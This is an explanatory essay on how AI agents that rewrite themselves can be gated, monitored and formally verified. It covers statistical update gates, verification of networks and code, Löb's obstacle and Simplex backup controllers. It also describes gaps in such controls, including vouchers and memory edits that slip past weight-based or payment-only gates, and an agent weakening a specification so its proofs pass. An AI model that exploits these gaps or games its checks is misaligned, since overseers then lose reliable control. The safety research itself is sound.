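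CUSUM doesn't need examples of failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) builds its alarms from records of agents working normally and adds up how surprising each new step is. But an alarm gives little information about the cause. The paper cites earlier work on groups of agents in which researchers looking back at a failure identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the responsible step only 14.2 percent.

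Self-modification makes "normal" hard to define. If an update teaches the agent to recognise more valid claims, refunds should rise, and the alarm is false. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn. The shop could recalculate the normal level after each update, but then it would miss a slow rise, as a gate does when it compares each version only with the one before. It is safer to keep the original baseline as well and have an employee explain any lasting departure from it.

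A monitor also adds less protection if it misses the same things as the gate. If each misses 10 percent of bad payments and their mistakes are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But *R-BED* points out that without evidence of independence, it is safer to assume that the combined miss rate is the smaller of the two rates, which here is 10 percent. Vouchers, for instance, would get past both a gate and a monitor that look only at payments. Outside reviewers from METR found in 2026 that large laboratories' monitoring of their own agents still had gaps.

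### An error budget for self-edits

Drift detection finds a bad update after the agent has started using it. A gate can also use statistics to accept or reject an update before it is installed.

Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises their score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that solve school mathematics problems. Another model proposed edits to their instructions, and edits were kept if they raised the score on the same 40 problems. The researcher had planted one harmful instruction, so removing it was a real improvement. Of the accepted edits, 30 to 42 percent brought no improvement on new problems, and 10 to 33 percent made the model worse.

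PACE replaces this gate with a betting game. It runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1. When only the new version solves a problem, the stake grows by half, and when only the old one does, the stake halves. PACE accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20. If the edit is worthless, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty, however often PACE checks the stake. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. In the same experiment, PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else.

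That 5 percent limit applies to each edit separately, whereas Wu and colleagues use increasingly strict tests to limit the error for the whole run. Every attempt, even a failed one, uses up part of this total error budget.

The gate, which decides whether to accept a proposed change, was tested on an image classifier that learns to sort photographs into 100 categories. The first proposed change was a version trained further at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 randomly drawn test images, the new version alone was right on 3,941 and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the change. The second candidate had also looked slightly better in development, but in the official test it alone was right on 401 images and the current version alone on 405, so the gate kept the current version. With only two attempts, this run shows that the procedure can work but not how often it errs.

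In a simulation of numerical software, the gate with a total budget made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons as a gate that accepted any change that looked promising. A third gate, which used the same 5 percent limit for every test, also made no mistakes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the first. In other simulations, the total budget reduced errors from between 3 and 4 percent of runs to about 0.2 percent. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that made no difference, and it also led the gate to reject some useful changes.

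*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces testing by reusing old test results and stopping as soon as the verdict is clear. In six recorded runs in which a model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed on average 19.4 percent of the possible test results and reached no wrong verdicts. The guarantee covers only the tasks in the test set.

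An average score can also hide losses on tasks that the agent used to do well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts these losses separately. Suppose the agent fails 20 percent of complaints, and the gate lets its score on the other 80 percent shift by three points on average. In the worst case the whole shift is a loss, which lowers the overall score by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, so the gate requires an overall gain of more than 2.4 points from the complaints that the agent used to fail. This requirement puts a ceiling on improvement, because an agent that already scores 98 percent can gain at most two points, and the gate would reject every further improvement. Measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the ceiling, but that takes more testing.

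All these guarantees need test data that represent the agent's future work, and a self-modifying agent can change that work. If the shop's agent becomes more generous, it may attract more people seeking refunds. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, explains that when an agent generates its own data or evaluator, the usual theorems no longer certify anything, though their conclusions may still be true.

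Stricter tests also make small improvements harder to detect. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a modest improvement had a 29 percent chance of passing at the ordinary 5 percent significance level. With the same amount of data, it had less than a 5 percent chance at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. They also prove that the expected number of acceptances is finite if the evidence from each attempt is limited in strength and the total error budget is finite. An agent that kept proposing changes forever would therefore eventually stop getting them approved.

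### How overlap limits a classifier

Scrivens studies a similar limit for *classifiers*, gates that use measurements of a proposed change to label it safe or unsafe. At step n, the *false acceptance rate* δₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and the *true positive rate* TPRₙ is the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops improving.

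The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements. Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the probability densities of the measurement x for safe and unsafe changes, and let A be the set of measurements that the gate accepts. Then δ is the integral of p₋ over A, and

TPR = ∫ₐ p₊ dx = ∫ₐ (p₊ / p₋) p₋ dx

with both integrals taken over A. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, splits the last expression into two factors. For any α > 1,

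TPR ≤ (∫ (p₊ / p₋)^α p₋ dx)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α)

The first factor depends on how much the two groups overlap, and the gate has no influence on it. Writing C for this factor and β for 1 − 1/α gives

TPR ≤ C × δ^β

so a gate that lets through very few unsafe changes must also reject most safe ones. For example, suppose the gate tightens its limit at each step so that δₙ = 1/n². With α = 3, TPRₙ is at most C/n^(4/3), and these numbers have a finite sum. The gate keeps the total risk finite, but it can expect to accept only a finite number of safe changes.

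Scrivens proves this for every limit that shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ with p > 1, provided the overlap is large enough to keep C finite. Scrivens acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover limits that shrink a little more slowly, such as 1/(n (ln n)²). With that limit, the total risk is still finite, but a classifier may be able to accept infinitely many safe changes.

Scrivens's figure of 87 safe changes in a million avoids infinity by looking at a million steps, with a total false acceptance rate of one. The best plan is to spread the risk evenly, so each step gets one in a million. Suppose the measurement is a single number, with a bell curve centred on 0 for unsafe changes and on 1 for safe ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible gate then accepts everything above some threshold. Only one unsafe change in a million exceeds 4.753, so that is the threshold. A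 safe change has to be 3.753 standard deviations above its own average to pass, which has a probability of 0.0000872. Over a million steps, this comes to

1,000,000 × 0.0000872 ≈ 87

accepted safe changes. Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a verifier that never accepts an unsafe change.

The figure of 87 is calculated as if all million proposals were safe, and the figure of one false acceptance as if they were all unsafe. If half are safe, the gate would accept about 44 good changes and 0.5 bad ones on average. The 500,000 comes from Scrivens's assumption that the verifier accepts half of all proposals, not from a measurement.

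Scrivens's limit depends most on the assumption that the overlap stays fixed, as it does when a gate has to judge every change from the same small amount of information. If the shop could take 25 independent measurements of each change, each with the same one-deviation gap, their average would have the five-deviation gap at which a gate can accept most safe changes. This is why Wu and colleagues' gate can keep working for a long time if it gets more test data.

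In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested how well 18 classifiers could judge random changes to a 240-weight neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both conditions. In one test, a random forest, a common type of classifier, accepted about 26 percent of unsafe changes and 33 percent of safe ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. A deep network that classified every training example correctly did little better on new ones.

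These classifiers used only the network's weights and did not run it. Two other methods that simulated each changed network in full accepted some safe changes and no unsafe ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence against judging a network by its weights alone, but much weaker evidence against gates that test behaviour. The conditions are also very strict, since any gate with a constant error rate, however low, eventually violates the first condition.

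### Accepting only changes close to a safe version

Scrivens's alternative starts with a version θ₀ that has passed a full safety check. Its *margin* m is how far its behaviour is from breaking the specification. A *Lipschitz constant* L limits how fast the behaviour can change: if the weights move by a distance d, the behaviour changes by at most L × d. Every version closer to θ₀ than

r = m / L

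must then be safe, because its behaviour can't change by as much as the margin. These versions form a ball around θ₀, and the gate accepts a change only if the new weights are inside it. This takes a fraction of a millisecond.

In 100 test journeys, for example, the simulated robot never came closer than 0.326 units to an obstacle. Dividing that distance by L, which Scrivens estimated at 44.57, gives a radius of 0.0073. The ball gate accepted all 500 changes proposed to it, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have got the same perfect score. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. The ball gate would have accepted fewer than one in a million changes of that larger size.

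The theorem about yes-or-no classifiers does not rule out the ball gate because it assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the measurements a gate uses. The ball gate measures distance from θ₀, and everything inside the ball is safe, so there is no overlap at short range. A learned classifier that received this distance as an input could draw the same boundary. Scrivens concludes that gates should use verification instead of classification, but the result depends on whether the gate has information that separates safe changes from unsafe ones, not on which method it uses.

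The guarantee also depends on L. For networks with up to 17,408 weights, Scrivens calculated values of L that are provably high enough. At the largest size, the provable radius was more than 700 times smaller than the one based on an estimate. For language models, Scrivens used estimates multiplied by a safety factor of five. Such estimates come from measuring how fast behaviour shifts in some directions of change, so they can miss a direction in which it shifts much faster.

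Scrivens tested the ball on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by changing a small add-on with 147,456 weights. "Safe" meant only that the model's *perplexity*, a measure of its error in predicting text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested inside the ball met this condition, as did 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens estimates that the gate would accept 35.2 percent of safe changes.

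Scrivens capped the radius in this test at 2.53, half the length of the starting weights. The formula, m/L, would have given a radius of about 97, based on a margin of 16.31 and an estimated L of 0.168. Perplexity hardly changed inside the much smaller ball, so the test provides little evidence about whether the formula's own radius would be safe. By the rule of three, 50 clean results are also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 percent.

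### When useful changes leave the ball

A system that stays inside one ball can't improve much. The robot's controller gained about 3 percent before it had used up nearly all the room in its ball. Before a system can improve further, somebody has to run the full safety check on a new version and draw a new ball around it.

This worked well for a simulated arm that learned to reach a target. Over ten balls, its performance improved, its margin roughly doubled and the balls grew. When there were obstacles, the best movements took the arm closer to the obstacles. In one typical run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the ball radius from 0.084 to 0.005, leaving almost no room for further changes. In another of the five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, which could not have happened with a correct Lipschitz constant.

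The largest test trained an add-on with about 1.3 million weights for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball, so the full safety check ran only 42 times, which saved about 80 percent of the checking time. But the full check consisted of ten harmful prompts, and ten safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

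When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, the check rejected the model 20 times out of 49, and the final model still failed it. The ball gate had accepted about three quarters of the steps, nearly the same share as before. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety check, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the guarantee, since a sound gate shouldn't let through an unsafe model. Part of the problem may be that a robot's path shifts smoothly as its weights change, whereas a tiny change can switch a language model's answer from refusing to complying. The score then jumps, so no Lipschitz constant can limit how fast it changes.

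The ball could still help the shop avoid repeating an expensive test after every small training step, as long as the test is good and the shop repeats it often. But the ball covers only the weights. When the agent stores a misleading memory or writes a script that issues vouchers, its weights don't change, so the distance from the safe version is zero and the gate doesn't reject either action.

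## What can formal proof guarantee about networks, code and self-modification?

With a correct Lipschitz constant, Scrivens's ball gate could never have accepted an unsafe change, but for the larger networks the constant was only an estimate. A *formal proof* relies on stated assumptions rather than estimates, and a computer can check each step from those assumptions to the conclusion. If the assumptions are true, the conclusion holds for every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. The shop would probably most like a proof about its agent's neural network, since nobody understands that part.

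### Proving a property of a two-neuron network

Many neural networks consist largely of *ReLU* neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose the shop has a tiny network that sets the compensation for a parcel that arrives on the wrong day. The input x is the number of days the parcel is late, from −1 (a day early) to 1. Two neurons compute

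h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

and the compensation, in hundreds of euros, is y = h₁ + h₂. The shop wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5, which is €150.

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to rule out a payment of €200. The method allows for both neurons reaching 1 together, which is impossible because a parcel can't be both a day early and a day late.

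*Case splitting* fixes this. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y is again at most 1. There are no other cases, so the network's payout never exceeds €100.

A neuron is undecided if the interval bounds don't show whether its input is positive or negative. Each undecided neuron may be on or off, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, like Young's problem about ambiguous principles, so no known method is always fast. They tried their verifier, Reluplex, on networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, yet Reluplex settled most of the properties they tested.

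Newer verifiers avoid many of the splits by using straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When these bounds are added, x cancels out and the total is 1, which proves the €100 limit without any splitting. In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, and the verifier then splits the neurons whose slack loosens the overall bound most.

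α,β-CROWN, a verifier that works this way, won the annual VNN-COMP competition every year from 2021 to 2024. In 2025 eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Over the years the competition's networks have ranged from the collision-avoidance ones, with about 13,000 weights, to an image classifier with 138 million.

However, a network's size is a poor guide to how much a verifier has proved about it. Verifiers typically prove *local robustness*, which means that the network's classification of a particular photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A narrow range of inputs makes the proof much easier because it settles in advance whether most of the neurons output zero. In the example, if x could only lie between 0.2 and 1, h₂ would always be 0.

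Local robustness also covers only one photograph at a time, and it can be checked because "slightly different pixels" is easy to express in numbers. Similarity between written complaints is harder to define, because a customer can reword a complaint completely without changing its meaning, or change its meaning by adding "not". Even with a much faster verifier, somebody would have to define which complaints count as the same.

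### What a weight update does to the proof

A proof about a network holds only for that network's exact weights. Suppose retraining changes the shop's small network to y = 1.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. The old proof no longer applies, but repeating its two cases gives maximum payments of €120 and €140, so the new network also stays below €150. If a later update produces y = 1.6h₁ + h₂, the first case reaches €160, which is above the limit, so the proof fails.

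Verifiers can save time by reusing case splits from the old network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that records which splits worked for the old network and starts with those on the new one. It was 2.4 times as fast on average as verifying from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the collision-avoidance networks. The saving is useful but modest. At 2.4 times the speed, a check that took a day would still take ten hours. The tool avoids some of the search for good splits, but it has to check every case again. The old splits would probably also be less useful if retraining changed the weights a lot.

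An agent that learns every week would therefore need a new proof every week, and the property proved has little to do with how the agent treats customers. The payment gate is a better candidate for formal proof because its code stays the same while the network changes.

### How Claude proved properties of 123 libraries

Proofs about ordinary code used to take a great deal of work. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. It guarantees that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the specification alone took experts years.

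In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published proofs of security properties for compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced the proofs. The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz tests for these libraries, so the researchers didn't have to invent a requirement for each one. They turned each test into a formal statement about every possible input, not only those the test had tried.

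The statement was that the program would end normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove this for 239 of the points at which tests enter the libraries. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs against the statements. It would have rejected a faulty step, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

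According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. They cover far more inputs than testing can. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs of up to 64 MB, and a fuzz test that ran for centuries would try almost none of them.

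While writing the proofs, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was in libexpat, which reads XML files. Certain inputs made it write past the end of the memory set aside for them, a mistake that attackers can often exploit. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs because the proof gets stuck exactly where the code can go wrong.

The proofs describe compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out, rather than the text a programmer wrote. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, favors this approach because it removes the need to trust the compiler, which may have bugs, and works for programs in any language. Leip's team published a proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the processor type in most laptops and servers. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, a less common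 type, so they don't automatically apply to the same libraries compiled for x86.

### What the proofs leave out

Anthropic's researchers assumed a simplified computer whose hardware makes no errors. Each program runs as a single thread, doing one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, and loads no further libraries while it runs. The proof doesn't cover bugs that appear only when two threads change the same record, or functions that the fuzz tests never call.

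A guarantee against crashes is also weak, because a program can send every refund to the wrong customer without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

Catching logic bugs takes a fuller specification, and some of the 2026 projects had one. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents proved security properties of the unmodified, compiled reference software for the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. One of these properties is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys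 can't read yesterday's messages.

Those proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a description of the processor. Anyone checking the result therefore has to read only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, although 26,000 lines is still a lot to read without missing a mistake.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

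Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to the specification and the *model*, the mathematical description of the program. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being hard, but several benchmarks support their argument.

When an AI system describes a program in a proof language, the description may not match the program. Researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude's model passed every check, but it closely matched the description in the original Raft paper and bore little resemblance to Etcd's version. In the same benchmark, leading models scored almost 100 percent for writing in correct form but only about 46 percent for matching the actual code.

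Working from compiled code avoids most of this problem, because software translates the instructions mechanically and one description of the processor works for every program. A team that has to write a model by hand can run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal account of how Python behaves. To test that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the roughly 850 differences were all known special cases.

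A specification can be wrong even if the model is perfect. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The shop could make the same mistake with its payment gate. Suppose an AI system proves that no customer receives more than €200 for an order without approval, but bases the proof on its own assumption that each order has only one payment. The proof is valid, but three unapproved payments of €150 for the same order still go through.

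Experts miss such errors too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for AI systems that write programs together with Lean proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which its creators had accepted. Another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite examined an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted the form of 89.5 percent of its statements, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. AI reviewers can help, but in a third study they missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

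The work left to people has therefore changed. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude could write proofs with little supervision, because a wrong proof fails the check, and that the trusted definitions were harder to write than the proofs. Succinct's reviewers found a formal theorem much easier to judge beside its English version. The exercise also exposed a technical error in 30 pages of the company's mathematics.

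An agent rewarded for every finished proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove until the proof is easy. DeepMind's project guards against this by accepting only proofs of the specification that people approved beforehand. An organization whose agent rewrites its own code would need the same safeguard. It could let the agent change the program and the proof freely, as long as the agent couldn't change the specification.

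Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", because people use it to mean such different things. A system's owner should ask for the exact statement that was proved and its assumptions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

### Scripts that carry their own proofs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, a method for safely running programs from an untrusted source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. Before running a program, the computer reads its instructions and generates a logical statement that is true only if the program obeys the policy. The program's supplier must provide a proof of that statement, which the computer checks. One of the method's first uses was for small programs that sort network messages inside an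 operating system's kernel.

Suppose the shop's policy is that a goodwill script may never pay more than €50, and the agent writes a script that pays whichever is smaller, the customer's claim x or €50. The gate generates the statement

min(x, 50) ≤ 50 for every x

and the agent supplies a very short proof. If the agent later changes the script to pay up to €500, the gate generates min(x, 500) ≤ 50. The old proof doesn't fit this statement, and no other proof exists, because the statement is false for a claim of €60.

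This approach suits self-modifying agents. The gate builds a new statement from each version of the code, so it never relies on a check of an earlier version. It also doesn't matter whether the code's author was honest or competent. Whoever proposes the change has to find the proof, which is the hard part. In the 1990s that was a programmer, and now it can be a language model.

### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

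The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to a whole AI system in 2003. His *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with one program for its ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its surroundings, the reward it should maximise and its own code. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that making the change now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search.

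The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Proving only that the rewrite beats the present program isn't enough. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

A gate of this type is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many improvements for the same reason that a sound rulebook misses safe programs. Some updates are improvements only if a certain computation never ends, and no sound set of axioms can prove this for every computation that never ends.

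A gate that must always answer, like the one Moser and colleagues studied, misses even more improvements because it has to give up on those whose proofs are too long to find. Missing improvements is a drawback but not a danger. Soundness is more doubtful in practice, since it requires axioms that correctly describe the machine's surroundings. To prove that a rewrite would earn better customer ratings, the shop's agent would need true axioms about how customers behave. Even with such axioms, it might correctly prove that a rewrite would raise ratings by giving larger refunds.

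Later systems named after the Gödel machine have generally replaced its proofs with tests. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machines use significance tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming benchmarks. It raised its score on one benchmark from 20 to 50 percent without proving that any change was an improvement.

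### Why a system can't simply trust its successor

A system that acts only on proofs faces a further problem when installing a successor that does the same. Let T be the axioms and rules that both versions use. The present version can't list everything its successor will do, because the successor will meet new situations and may be better at finding proofs. It would need a general argument that the successor acts only if T proves the action is safe, that whatever T proves is true, and that every action will therefore be safe.

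The middle step causes the trouble. Write □P for "T proves P". To trust its successor, the present version needs T to prove

□P → P

for each statement P of the form "this action is safe". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this only if it can already prove P itself. The present version would therefore have to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

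Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, where □P means that T proves P. Let T′ be T with the added axiom that P is false. Then T′ proves that □P is false, which means that T doesn't prove P. T′ also proves that if T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves P.

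One way round the obstacle is for each version to use a slightly weaker formal system than the one before. A system that includes the axiom "everything T proves is true" can trust a successor that uses T, and a stronger system can trust that one in turn. The chain ends after a fixed number of updates, but this may matter little in practice, since an agent that started at level 1,000 could be updated every week for 19 years. A more awkward drawback is that each version could prove a little less than its predecessor, even though the updates are meant to improve the agent.

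Other researchers have replaced certainty with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it allows for a tiny error in them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that comes to trust its own future beliefs as it runs. These results weaken the obstacle in theory, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its trust in its future beliefs does not prove that its next action is safe.

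The Löbian obstacle arises only when safety depends on the successor's own reasoning, so the best answer for the shop is probably to avoid that dependence. A successor could attach a proof to each action, and a fixed gate would check the proof before the action took effect. The shop's owners would have to trust T and the checker, but no version of the agent would have to vouch for the next one. The filter on payments is better still, because the proof that it never releases an excessive payment holds whatever the agent believes or proves.

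### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe in the real world?

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees from payments to physical harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that a given accident has a less than one in a million chance of happening.

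Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. A 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell was close to the limit of what anyone could do. Working out whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a whole human body over several years. Even with perfect rules, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

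Dickson also points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to rule out certain faults in the landing software. But on one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk in a Mars mission. Even a perfect proof about the program would not have reduced the risks from the parachute, the weather or the electronics.

One reply to the essay is that it attacks a stronger claim than many of the proposals make. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds genetic material to order, will not make the sequences on a list of known pathogens by analysing the machine's software, without simulating a human body. Steve Omohundro, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified, instead of trying to verify whatever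 they have already built. He also expected AI to quickly increase both the need for proofs and the means of producing them.

Omohundro has turned out to be largely right about the means of verification. Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification much until it was too late, yet two years later AI systems were proving properties of widely used software in a few weeks. But those proofs all concern programs, whose rules people specified completely when they designed the processor. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reveal the missing rules of biology. A synthesiser verified to refuse every sequence on its list will still build a dangerous sequence that nobody has added.

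But a world model doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Bridge engineers assume heavier traffic and stronger winds than they expect, and the bridge is safe as long as actual conditions are no worse. Similarly, a synthesiser could refuse any order that even slightly resembles a known pathogen, though it would also refuse some harmless research orders. A proof can establish that the machine applies this rule, but only experiments can show whether the rule is cautious enough.

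This kind of caution is harder with a self-modifying agent. Engineers know that a bridge will either stand or fall. But a world model for the shop's agent has to include every way the agent can affect a customer, and the agent adds new ways whenever it writes a tool.

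## How do aviation, medicine and AI law handle systems that change after approval?

Aviation engineers, medical regulators and lawmakers also have to approve systems without a complete model of what they will do, and they don't try to list every possible failure. An aircraft designer can make sure a safe program takes over in time, and a medical regulator can approve a set of future changes along with the product.

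### Flying with an unverified controller

The *Simplex architecture* lets an aircraft fly under a control program that nobody has proved safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes its three parts. The *advanced controller*, which normally flies the aircraft, performs well but is too complex to verify, perhaps because it contains a neural network. The *baseline controller* performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. They also verify the *decision module*, which switches control between the two.

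An aircraft can be within its limits and still be unable to stay within them. Its state is *admissible* if it is within all the limits now, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can take over now and keep the aircraft within them from then on.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 100 metres above flat ground and never descends faster than 10 metres per second. The baseline controller simply pulls up. From the fastest descent, the drone sinks another 40 metres before it starts to climb. The decision module checks the height once a second and hands control to the baseline controller if the drone is below 150 metres:

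0 m (ground) —— 100 m (limit) —— 140 m (lowest recoverable height) —— 150 m (switch)

At 120 metres the drone is still within its limit, but if it is descending at full speed, it will drop to 80 metres before it can pull up. If it starts the same manoeuvre at 140 metres, it will drop to exactly 100.

The decision module checks the drone's height only once a second, so switching at 140 metres could be too late. A drone descending past 141 metres would be at 131 by the next check, and pulling up would take it down to 91. The engineers therefore set the threshold at 150 metres, adding the 10 metres that the drone can lose between checks. In a steep dive, the module might measure heights of 163, 153 and 143 metres. It switches at the third check, and the drone sinks to 103 metres before climbing.

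The module's switch works regardless of why the drone was diving, whether the network met unfamiliar weather or an update damaged it. The engineers only had to know how fast the drone can descend and how much height it loses while pulling up.

Control shouldn't return to the advanced controller too soon, because a faulty one could put the drone straight back into a dive. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a minimum waiting time, long enough for the baseline controller to stabilise the system. Simplex would prevent a crash, but a drone with a badly damaged network might still spend its whole flight diving and recovering without reaching its destination.

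Fighter aircraft use the same idea in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents them from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The unverified controller here is often a human pilot, who may have lost consciousness.

Engineers differ over how much of the system they need to verify in advance. Some focus mostly on verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Others assume nothing about the backup and have the computer calculate an escape path during the flight. The computer stores the latest path it has found to be safe, and the aircraft can return to that path at any time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes some versions in which the computer also uses a stored path if checking a new command takes too long. A slow check then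 makes the aircraft fly less well without making it unsafe.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) also points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup safety controller and the decision module both run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection.

### NASA's experience with aircraft that adapt

NASA has flown aircraft whose controllers adjusted themselves in flight, with mixed results. In November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. The plane's controller adjusted its own sensitivity to suit speed and altitude. Adams had recovered from a spin, but the controller then began to oscillate with its sensitivity too high, and the aircraft couldn't pull out of its dive.

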